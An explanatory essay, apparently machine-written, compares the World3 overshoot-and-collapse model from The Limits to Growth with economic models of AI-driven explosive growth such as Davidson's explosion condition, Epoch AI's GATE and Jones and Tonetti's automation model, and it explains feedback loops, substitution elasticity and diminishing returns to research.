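# What the Limits to Growth debate teaches about forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth

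## The two forecasts and the ideas needed to compare them

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used World3, a computer model of world population, industry, food, resources and pollution. They concluded that on unchanged trends the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. They also thought that people could still avoid the decline, and that starting early would improve the odds.

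Half a century later, some economists and AI researchers work with models in which growth accelerates instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, could grow by more than 30% annually before 2100. He judged it plausible but far from certain. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe simulations in which growth passes 30% a year once AI has automated between 50% and 70% of the useful tasks in the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, sends output towards infinity within six years.

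The older forecast began with Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager who in 1968 brought thirty people from ten countries to Rome to discuss the predicament of mankind. That meeting led to the Club of Rome, an informal international association. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had turned to the study of management, attended a Club meeting in 1970 and sketched a model of the world economy and ecosystem on the flight home, according to *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). His method, system dynamics, simulates how quantities change when each affects the others. Forrester later published his own model, World2. His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built its successor, World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. *The Limits to Growth*, the book about World3, had sold 10 million copies by 2012.

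The AI growth literature has no such founding moment. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, go back to a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, who added machine intelligence to a standard growth model and found that growth rose from 4.3% a year to about the rate at which computing capacity improves, 40% a year in his numbers. In 2018 Philippe Aghion and two co-authors treated AI as the latest stage of automation and found that it could lead to anything from modest to runaway growth, depending on what is hard to automate. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, surveyed the range of possibilities. Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far off transformative AI might be. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released the simulation that Potlogea and Ho use and described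 it in *GATE* (2025).

The two forecasts are worth comparing because they rest on similar reasoning. In World3, factories make goods, some of the goods are new factories, and the new factories make more goods. In GATE, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of the output pays for more computing power. (This parallel is an inference from the two descriptions; neither source draws it.) Both forecasts extend these loops far beyond experience, since nobody has seen a world economy exhaust its resources and collapse, or grow by 30% in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu, on the explosive-growth side, acknowledge that economists must push their models past the range in which data have tested them to predict such growth. Both forecasts could come true, one after the other. But similar loops lead to opposite endings, so much of the difference must come from the rest of each model.

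### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which something fills or drains it. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and drain control its flows. Population is a stock that births increase and deaths reduce. Industrial capital, meaning factories, machines and trucks, is a stock that grows through investment and shrinks as equipment wears out.

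A feedback loop exists when a flow depends on the stock that it fills or drains. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. Meadows and colleagues give the example of a bank account at 7% interest, where $100 earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and more than $8 in the third, because each year's interest adds to the sum that earns the next. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. Deaths also form a balancing loop. If 5% of a population of 10,000 die each year and there are no births, 500 people die in the first year, 475 in the second and about 450 in the third, so deaths fall as the population does. Real populations and capital stocks have both kinds of loop, and they grow for as long as the reinforcing loop is stronger.

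Loops also take time to act, and the delay makes them hard to control. Donella Meadows, the first-named author of the 1972 book, later wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System* that the length of a delay is probably the most common kind of critical number in a system. Her example was a fourth-floor bathtub with its water heater in the basement. Someone who turns up the hot tap feels no change at first, turns it further, and later gets water that is much too hot. Forrester had seen the same thing in companies, where managers who responded too late or too strongly to a change in sales caused waves of hiring and layoffs.

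The corresponding pattern in a whole economy is overshoot and collapse, in which the economy grows past a sustainable level and then falls steeply. World3's standard run, the reference scenario with every parameter at its default value, follows this path. Nonrenewable resources run out around the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population drop steeply. The features of the run that matter most here are a reinforcing loop, a limit and a late response.

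Generation time is the time needed to go once around a loop. If every woman has two daughters, the population doubles every generation. Over a century, 25-year generations give four doublings, or sixteenfold growth, while 20-year generations give five doublings, or thirty-two-fold growth. A loop's speed therefore depends on its generation time as well as its strength. Yeast cells can double every ten minutes, while a new power station or refinery takes several years to build.

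### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives the approximate doubling time, which is 10 years at 7% and 35 years at 2%. The rule is less accurate at high rates: at 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, but the exact answer is about 2.6. In the 35 years that an economy growing at 2% a year takes to double, one growing at 30% would become roughly 9,700 times larger. A delay in noticing a problem also matters more when growth is faster. Over a five-year delay, the first economy grows by about 10% and the second nearly quadruples.

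Explosive growth means growth of world output above 30% a year. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, and output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, by Davidson's account. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so an economy that crashes and then rebounds quickly to its old level does not qualify.

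In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so fast that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose an economy takes 32 years to double, then 16, then 8, then 4, and so on. However many times it doubles, all the doublings fit into 64 years, because the sum 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + ... never exceeds 64. At first, this economy looks much like one growing at a steady 2%.

| Year | Output at a steady 2% a year | Output when each doubling takes half as long as the last |
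|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 48 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 56 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 60 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 62 | 3.4 | 32 |
| 63 | 3.5 | 64 |

The finite date, year 64 in this example, is called the singularity, a mathematical term that implies nothing about machine minds. Growth in the right-hand column starts at about 1.6% a year and passes 30% around year 60, so explosive growth begins about four years before the singularity. Explosive growth could also occur without a singularity if the growth rate settled at a constant 35% a year.

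Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out infinite output, but that an economy could follow a curve toward it for a while, until it meets a limit such as land or energy. The Club of Rome was concerned with limits of this kind.

Both groups of modellers saw rising growth rates in the historical record. Meadows and colleagues called the growth of world population "super-exponential" because its rate had risen from about 0.3% a year in 1650 to 2.1% in 1970. Davidson finds the same shape in world output, whose annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One simple curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to the output data goes to infinity by 2047. Davidson also gives weight to the other pattern in the data, the steady 2% growth of the past century or so.

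### Output and its inputs

The AI growth models come from economics and start from a production function, a rule for how much output given quantities of inputs produce. The inputs are usually labour and capital. Economists commonly assume that doubling every input doubles output, because a second earth with the same people and machines would produce as much as the first. Doubling only the machines less than doubles output, because workers soon have more machines than they can use.

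How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If vans become 1% cheaper relative to drivers, and delivery firms respond by raising the number of vans per driver by half a percent, σ is 0.5. If they raise it by 2%, σ is 2. σ is 0 when neither input can replace the other at all, as with the bicycle frames and wheels that Trammell and Korinek mention. Ten frames make ten bicycles, whether there are twenty wheels or a million.

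The dividing line is σ = 1. Suppose a workshop uses one unit of each of two equally important inputs to make one unit of output, then gets a hundred times as much of the first input and no more of the second. Output rises about thirtyfold if σ = 2, tenfold if σ = 1, and not quite twofold if σ = 0.5. In the last case, even an unlimited supply of the first input would never push output past two units. An input whose scarcity caps output however abundant the others become is called an essential input, or weak link. For World3 the obvious candidate is the stock of minerals and fuels. For the AI growth models it is the work that machines cannot yet do, and much in these models depends on the automated share, f, which is the fraction of tasks in a sector that machines do instead of people. In the revised version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023)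 put the elasticity between labour and capital today at no more than 1. For them, the central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself.

Output can also rise without extra inputs. If a bakery with the same ovens and bakers makes 102 loaves where it used to make 100, economists say its total factor productivity has risen by 2%. Total factor productivity growth is all the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, and over the long run most of it comes from better ideas. In many models those ideas come from research, so people (or AI systems) who do research are in effect another input.

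*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and found the same tendency across industries, products and firms. β (beta) measures the strength of these diminishing returns to research. If β is 0, progress never gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of the level of technology doubles the effort needed for the next 1% improvement, and if β is 3, it multiplies that effort by eight. Most of the argument about AI and growth is about whether diminishing returns outweigh the reinforcing loop in which ideas raise output, output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas.

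### What to ask of both kinds of model

Some questions concern what the models contain. How easily, if at all, can something else replace the scarce input? Which feedback loops did the modellers include or leave out, and how long does each take to complete? What physical limits did they allow for? World3 has a stock of nonrenewable resources that can only fall. The GATE model, described in *GATE* (2025), lets users add an input in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources, and choose how much it limits growth.

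Other ideas concern the numbers in a model. Modellers calibrate a model when they set its parameters, from data or from judgement, before running it. World3 has more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Parameter sensitivity is the effect of changing a number on a model's results. In the bank account example, $100 becomes about $2,950 in fifty years at 7% interest and about $4,690 at 8%. Structural sensitivity is the effect of changing an equation or a loop. If the owner also spends 7% of the balance every year, a balancing loop that the first calculation left out, the account at 7% interest still holds $100 after fifty years. Here, adding the loop changes the result far more than adding a percentage point of interest.

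Forecasts, scenarios and warnings fail in different ways, so we need to know which of them a model's results were meant to be before judging how they have fared. Meadows and colleagues printed extrapolations of national incomes to the year 2000 but added that they were not predictions. Potlogea and Ho say that they built GATE for qualitative insight, not precise figures. World3's results can be checked against more than fifty years of data, while the AI growth models have only a few years of data to be checked against, and their most striking results depend on a degree of automation that the world economy has not reached.

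## How World3 produces overshoot and collapse

World3 grew out of the sketch that Forrester made after the Club of Rome's 1970 meeting. According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), Forrester had a working first version, World1, early in July 1970, and Club members spent ten days studying it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, later that month. The Club then set up a one-year, $250,000 research programme at MIT under Dennis Meadows, while Forrester separately built World2. World2 had five stocks: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Each had an inflow and an outflow except natural resources, which had only an outflow.

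Meadows's team started from World2 and broke its large stocks into smaller ones. World3 divides World2's single stock of people into four age groups, so a baby adds nothing to the birth rate for fifteen years. It also has a stock of service capital, such as schools, hospitals and banks, and several stocks of land. According to Hecox, by the summer of 1971 none of the changes had made a major difference to the crises the model forecast.

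The 1972 book contained graphs and diagrams but no equations. The team published the equations in 1974 in *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, a 637-page technical volume that probably sold no more than a few hundred copies, according to Wolfram's *World3*, the notes to a later translation of the model. The 1974 model differs slightly from the 1972 one in its numbers and structure, according to PyWorld3's *The World3 model revisited in Python*. The open-source project WorldDynamics lists the 1974 version's tables and its 149 equations with their page numbers.

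### Twelve stocks in five sectors

According to American Scientist, only 12 of World3's roughly 150 equations are level equations, which update a stock, and 21 are rate equations, which set a flow. The others carry information from one part of the model to another. Service capital, for instance, affects population through about a dozen steps. The delays behave like extra stocks, and counting them raises the number of stocks from 12 to 29.

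The population sector contains the four age groups. Births depend on the number of women aged 15 to 44 and on how many children they have, which falls as industrial output per person rises, though only after a generation or two. Deaths depend on life expectancy, which the program calculates by multiplying a normal value by four factors, one each for food, health services, pollution and crowding. If the program added the factors, a complete lack of food would remove only one term from the sum. Multiplying them takes life expectancy to zero in that case, so the program has to keep the result between 20 and 80 years.

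In World3's capital sector, each unit of annual industrial output requires a fixed amount of industrial capital. Some of the output goes to consumption, some to services and some to farming, and whatever remains becomes new industrial capital. In 1982 Donella Meadows listed the fixed ratio and the treatment of investment as a remainder among the World3 assumptions she considered most dubious. Machines stand idle when there are too few people to run them, but workers beyond the number needed add nothing to industrial output.

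The agricultural sector has stocks of arable land, land that farmers could still clear, land under cities and factories, and soil fertility. Food output is mostly arable land multiplied by yield, and yield responds less and less to spending on inputs. The first $40 per hectare triples yield, while going from $960 to $1,000 raises it by only 2%. When food per person matches what people at that income want, farming receives 10% of industrial output. When it falls to half that, farming receives 20%.

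As in World2, nonrenewable resources form a single stock. The rate of use is population multiplied by use per person, which follows an S-shaped curve as industrial output per person rises. When industrial output per person doubles from $200 to $400, resource use per person roughly triples. It levels off at seven times the 1970 world average, or about the American rate that year.

The pollution sector covers only long-lived poisons such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. Industry and farming release them, and they do harm after a delay. The environment breaks them down more slowly as they accumulate. Pollution harms soil long before it harms people. At ten times the 1970 level of pollution, life expectancy falls by 1%, but land loses 10% of its fertility each year, before any natural recovery. At thirty times the 1970 level, the figures are 5% and 50%.

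### A level equation and a table function

At each step of the simulation, the program updates industrial capital like this:

capital now = capital one step ago + length of step × (investment − depreciation)

In DYNAMO, the programming language of Forrester's group, the same line is IC.K = IC.J + DT × (ICIR.JK − ICDR.JK). J and K stand for two successive moments, and JK for the interval between them. The other level equations have the same form, with births and deaths, or pollution and its breakdown, in place of investment and depreciation.

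A table function is a list of points that the program joins with straight lines. World3 uses one wherever its developers could draw the rough shape of a relationship but had no formula for it. The most important one in the standard run sets the share of industrial capital that goes to obtaining resources, such as by mining and drilling, according to how much of the original resources remain. Only the rest of the capital produces output.

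An invented economy with 300 units of industrial capital illustrates the effect. Three units of capital make one unit of output a year, and a quarter of the output becomes new industrial capital. Equipment lasts 15 years, so 20 units wear out each year. The first two columns come from World3, and the others are calculated from the invented numbers.

| Resources remaining | Share of capital used to obtain them | Industrial output | New capital | Yearly change in capital |
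|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | 95 | 23.8 | +3.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 90 | 22.5 | +2.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | 50 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| 20% | 70% | 30 | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 2.5 | −17.5 |

Depletion has no effect on industry until 40% of the resources have been used. Growth stops when 40% are left, and soon afterwards the economy is shrinking fast. The turn is sudden largely because of the numbers in the second column.

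### The standard run

From 1900 to 1970 the standard run roughly follows history. Population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, mainly because the death rate falls faster than the birth rate, and industrial output, food and services per person grow exponentially. About 95% of the resources of 1900 remain in 1970. Depletion then speeds up because the population keeps growing and each person uses more as income rises.

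Once the best deposits have gone, obtaining the same amount of material takes more capital, and less remains for making goods. Investment falls below depreciation and industrial capital starts to shrink. The reinforcing loop that built the economy now runs backwards, because less capital means less output and less output means less investment. Farms and hospitals decline with industry, since they depend on it for fertiliser, machinery and energy. They also make things worse for industry. As food and services fall short, both take a larger share of industrial output, and the remainder for new factories gets smaller still. (The levels of food and services that people want fall along with income in the model, which softens this effect.)

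Population keeps rising for a while, because many young people have yet to have children and family habits change slowly, then falls when a lack of food and health care raises the death rate. In the reference run of the 1974 volume, industrial output and food per person peak around 2015, population around 2030 at about 7 billion, and pollution around 2035.

Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off their graphs because they thought the numbers were only approximate. They also considered the model valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. They did not try to model how people's behavior would change in a collapse, as it surely would.

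### More resources and better technology

The standard run assumes a supply of resources that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, an estimate that critics disputed. *The Limits to Growth* tested this estimate with another run that doubled the supply. In that run, industry grew larger and released more pollution than the environment could absorb. Pollution cut food production and raised the death rate, and resources were still severely depleted by the end.

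Doubling the supply adds little time when use grows exponentially. At 4% annual growth, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts about 60, and a 500-year supply lasts fewer than 80.

The authors went on to add one technology after another, most of them starting in 1975.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
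| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts the use of new materials per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, after arable land runs out |
| The same, with twice the yield per hectare | Pollution |
| The resource and pollution measures, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
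| All of these measures | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together, before 2100 |

World3 has no variable for technology in general. To represent an invention, the authors changed one of the model's numbers from a chosen year onward. Each improvement therefore happens once, while the economy keeps growing. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, total pollution returns to its original level after output doubles twice. In the run with doubled yields, industrial output soon quadruples and pollution rises despite the controls. If pollution per unit instead fell by a steady percentage every year, the reductions could in principle keep pace with growth for much longer.

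### The stabilised runs

Meadows and colleagues next tried to slow the reinforcing loops. They first held population constant from 1975 by making births equal deaths. Industrial capital then grew even faster, used up resources and collapsed. Holding capital constant while population grew did not prevent collapse either. When they stopped population growth in 1975 and capital growth in 1985, the severe collapse disappeared, but resources still dwindled and industrial output eventually declined.

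A lasting equilibrium took seven policies, all but the halt to capital growth beginning in 1975:

1. Births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment in industrial capital only replaces what wears out.
2. Industry uses a quarter as many resources per unit of output as in 1970.
3. People spend more of their income on services such as education and health, and less on factory goods.
4. Industry and farming release a quarter as much pollution per unit of output as in 1970.
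5. Capital goes to food production even where it would earn more elsewhere, so that everyone has enough to eat.
6. Farmers put soil preservation first, for example by composting city waste and returning it to the land.
7. Industrial equipment lasts longer.

In this run, population settles slightly above its 1970s level, and life expectancy is nearly 70 years. Food per person is more than twice the 1970 average. Average income is about $1,800 a year, half the American level at the time and three times the world average. Resources still decline, but slowly enough for industry to adapt.

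*The Limits to Growth* accepted that nobody could stop growth so abruptly. It replaced the first policy with perfect birth control, an average desired family of two children, and an economy that aims to keep industrial output per person near its 1975 level. The run remained stable, with a larger population and fewer goods per person than under the first policy. When the same policies started in 2000 instead of 1975, food and resource shortages arrived before 2100. During the extra 25 years of growth, the simulated world used about as many resources as it would have used in 125 years under the earlier start.

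### Later versions

The authors revised World3 for *Beyond the Limits* (1992). That book did not describe the equations either, but in *Lethal Model 2*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (1992) worked out seven changes from a computer program the authors gave him. They cut the normal lifetime of farmland from 6,000 years to 1,000 to reflect faster erosion, and slightly changed the relationship between farm inputs and food to reflect better yields. They reduced resource use per unit of output to match the data, and let industry invest in pollution control. They also lowered birth rates and desired family size, and strengthened the effect of health services on life expectancy.

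The results hardly changed. In the 1992 baseline, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and falls to about 5% of its peak by 2100. Population grows until about 2035 and then drops by more than half by 2100. Nordhaus was disappointed that the model had changed so little after twenty years of developments in economics and science. A further version accompanied the 2004 edition and included measures of human welfare and ecological footprint.

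Other teams built rival models. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel divided the world into regions for the Club of Rome's second report in 1974, and a team in Argentina built the Bariloche model to study how a reorganised society could meet everyone's basic needs.

### Why the authors expected collapse

Meadows and colleagues thought collapse followed from the structure of the world economy, and that the exact numbers mattered much less. They began with how a growing population can meet its carrying capacity, the largest number its environment can support. If its growth slows in time, the population levels off. If it responds late, it passes the limit and falls back, perhaps several times. If it damages the environment while above the limit, the carrying capacity falls too, and the population falls much further. Deer without predators can do this by overgrazing their range until the soil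 erodes.

Like the last case, World3 combines exponential growth, finite limits, late responses and lasting damage. Very intensive farming, for example, wears out land. In the 1974 tables, raising yields to five times the normal level cuts the life of farmland from 6,000 years to about 330.

*The Limits to Growth* devotes much of its explanation to delays. Its detailed example, DDT, is a long-lived insecticide. The book calculates that if DDT use began to decline in 1970 and reached zero in 2000, the amount in fish would keep rising for 11 years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. So when people act only once they see harm, the harm keeps growing for years after they act. Population also responds slowly. It can keep growing for as long as 70 years after fertility falls below replacement level, about two children per couple, because the large younger generations have yet to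 become parents.

Delays matter more when growth is fast. *The Limits to Growth* illustrates this by comparing the world economy to a car whose blindfolded driver follows a passenger's instructions. The driver can manage at low speed, but at normal speed, or with constant acceleration, the instructions come too late.

*The Limits to Growth* varied some of World3's inputs to support its claim that the model's structure matters more than the exact numbers. There was little data on how pollution affects life expectancy, for instance, so the book tried several curves and found that the choice did not substantially alter the model's behaviour. It held that different numbers could change the timing of a collapse but not prevent one. *Beyond the Limits* (1992) was more cautious, reporting that overshoot and collapse had been "by far the most frequent outcome" in thousands of runs over the years.

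The large number of runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs share many assumptions. In the published 1972 runs, technology raises a limit once and then stops improving, and no price mechanism encourages people to save a scarce resource or replace it. Exponential growth has to end under those conditions, even without a computer model to show it. It is harder to establish that growth ends in collapse, because that depends on how long the responses take and how much lasting damage the overshoot does. The authors' sketches of carrying capacity show a growing population levelling off when the response comes in time.

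## How economic models produce explosive growth from AI

Meadows and colleagues represented a new technology by changing one of World3's numbers in a chosen year. The AI growth models have an equation for technology instead, usually some version of this one:

growth rate of technology = c × R ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort, c is a constant, and β measures diminishing returns to research. Economists call the equation an idea production function. More researchers speed up progress, and a higher level of technology slows it down, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

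### Why human research gives steady growth

For technology to keep growing steadily, R has to rise in step with A^β, so research effort has to grow β times as fast as technology. In *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation quotes Bloom and colleagues' estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That is growth of about 5.3% a year. With β at 3.1, the value Davidson and colleagues use for the economy in general, it sustains technology growth of about 1.7% a year.

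In these models, when people do the research, growth settles at a pace set by how fast the research workforce grows. Richer countries do not have more children, so higher output does not produce more researchers, and growth does not speed up.

Davidson argues that before about 1880, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. He thinks this loop explains why growth kept accelerating for most of the past 10,000 years. During the demographic transition, people began to have fewer children as they became richer. More output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating within a few decades. AI systems that could do the work of people, including research, would restore the loop, because an economy can build more of them whenever it has more output. Davidson accepts that the older data are poor, so the history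 supports the loop but doesn't settle how strong it was.

Davidson also argues that standard models of the recent, steady period tend to predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. He adds that growth has risen greatly before, so even someone who distrusts all such models should find it odd to rule out another rise. He did find a survey that points against explosive growth, in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the experts rated their own expertise at about six out of ten, and nobody had shown them the longer record of growth or prompted them to think about AI. The published forecasts to 2100 that he examined are also weak evidence, because most assume that technology advances at a constant rate set outside the model, so AI cannot speed it up.

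Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments two years later and found three ways AI could raise growth about tenfold. An AI workforce that grows with output would bring back the old feedback loop. That workforce could also expand very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short period would itself cause a large jump in output. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

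### When output pays for the researchers

A hypothetical economy shows when the loop is strong enough to speed up growth. Machines do all the research, their number is proportional to output, and output is proportional to technology, A. Research input, R, therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A ÷ A^β. If growth starts at 2% a year, it accelerates as A rises when β is below 1, stays at 2% when β equals 1, and slows when β is above 1.

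| Level of technology | Growth if β = 0.5 | Growth if β = 1 | Growth if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |

If β is below 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth is hyperbolic. Above 1 they fall behind, and since β is about 3 for the economy in general, this loop could not cause explosive growth by itself. The models that produce explosive growth need other loops as well.

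### The explosion condition

Davidson and colleagues get explosive growth by splitting technology into parts that differ in how quickly research becomes harder. Software research makes AI systems more efficient, hardware research makes chips better, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Their model has a separate β for each kind of research and four automated shares: f_Y in the production of goods, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in general research.

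We can find the condition for explosive growth by considering what happens if the AI workforce grows by 1%. The simplified derivation below arrives at their formula.

1. The size of the AI workforce is the amount spent on chips, multiplied by the quality of the chips and by the efficiency of the software. A 1% rise in any of the three therefore makes the workforce 1% larger.
2. In a sector where machines do a fraction f of the tasks, a 1% larger AI workforce raises the total labour input, human and machine, by f%. (This holds if σ between tasks is 1. If σ is lower, the tasks left to people hold the total back.)
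3. If research effort rises by 1% and stays there, the level of technology ends up 1/β% higher than it would have been. Software therefore improves by f_S/β_S%, hardware by f_H/β_H% and general technology by f_A/β_A%.
4. Higher output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output again. If capital earns a share α of national income, each 1% gain grows to 1/(1−α)% in the end. With α at one third, the gains are 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ..., which adds up to 1.5. General technology thus raises output by f_A/((1−α)β_A)%.
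5. AI workers in goods production raise the labour input by f_Y%. Labour earns only 1−α of income, so output at first rises by (1−α)f_Y%, and the extra capital in step 4 brings this back up to f_Y%.
6. Spending on chips rises in proportion to output. Adding up the gains in software, hardware and output shows how much the first 1% has added to the AI workforce.

If the total is more than 1%, each trip around the loop adds more than the last, and growth explodes. The condition is:

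f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. Labour receives around two thirds of national income, so 1−α is about 0.67, and the thresholds follow by division.

| What machines automate | Sum if they automate all of it | Share that triggers an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production only | 1 | 100% |
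| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| General research only | 0.48 | None |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| All four equally | 7.48 | 13% |

The last threshold rounds to 13% for any labour share from a third to three quarters. It depends much more on hardware, which supplies 5 of the 7.48. A β of 0.2 means that each doubling of chip quality raises the effort needed for the next 1% by only about 15%. This fits the eighteenfold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues found, because chip density has doubled some twenty times since the early 1970s. Their evidence made chips the famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but it also gives hardware the strongest feedback loop in the condition. Other plausible values of β would move the thresholds.

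Automation below the threshold still speeds up growth, because each pass through the loop adds to it. In this simplified version, automating a fraction f of every sector multiplies the long-run growth rate by (1−f) ÷ (1−7.48f). An economy that would otherwise grow at 2% a year would grow at about 3% with 5% automation, 7% with 10% and 17% with 12%. Growth could settle above 30% only if automation were in a narrow band just below 13%, and the economy would take a long time to reach that rate.

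The condition gives no dates. The six years to a singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation come from calibrating it to trends in AI progress. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when that will happen. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, the sum is about 1.32. If the β of software research is exactly 1, software research contributes 1 to the sum, and the 5% automation elsewhere makes growth explosive. Most of that additional contribution comes from hardware research. The philosopher Toby Ord objects to the simulation's use of continuous equations. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if further tasks are automated fast enough.

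Estimates without these loops are far lower. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu added up the savings from automating particular tasks over the next ten years, with no link from higher output back to research. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his data and estimated 0.7 points.

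### GATE

Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, contains similar loops, but it also calculates how much a society would choose to invest in them. It has three modules. The first turns spending on chips, chip factories and research into effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into automation. The compute used to train AI systems determines which tasks they can do, and the compute used to run them determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks. The third combines human and digital workers with capital to produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

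Users of Epoch AI's model choose whether people whose tasks are automated all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce permanently. The real outcome is presumably somewhere in between, but Epoch AI left out the middle cases to keep the model simple.

In GATE, an imaginary social planner divides output between consumption, AI and other capital to maximize the total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. In the basic version the planner knows the future, so it invests heavily before automation pays off, which helps to explain the size of the spending in GATE's results. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes runs with explosive growth in which more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output goes back into AI, even when the planner does not know how many tasks AI can automate. According to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try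 macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which is more than seven times its recent rate.

Some features of GATE hold growth back. Building chip factories or other capital costs more when done quickly. One optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much compute full automation needs, and another makes the planner undervalue research because some of its benefits go to other people. GATE also leaves out all technical progress unrelated to AI.

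Other omissions probably raise GATE's growth rates. Training data never run short in the model, and its list of tasks is fixed, so people cannot move into new kinds of work that machines are unable to do. Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, called some of the assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of AI models controversial, but welcomed GATE as "a starting point to argue about". Epoch AI listed calibrating the model to real-world data as future work. GATE's growth rates are therefore better evidence of how much growth its feedback loops can produce than of what will happen in a given year.

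### Jones and Tonetti's model

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti start from the historical record in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat every good as the product of many tasks, each done by a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so every task is essential. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, the automated share in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

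They found that switching a task from a person to a machine brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. In private business, machines' productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

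To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added an idea production function with a β of 3, in which research uses a fixed share of output. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and both changes raise the output that funds research. Jones and Tonetti ran this model with two calibrations. In one, machines keep improving faster than people by the historical margin. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where that margin is 9.5 percentage points a year.

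Each calibration has three versions of the distant future. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people have to do 3% of the tasks forever. In the third, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
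| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosion in the 22nd century | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

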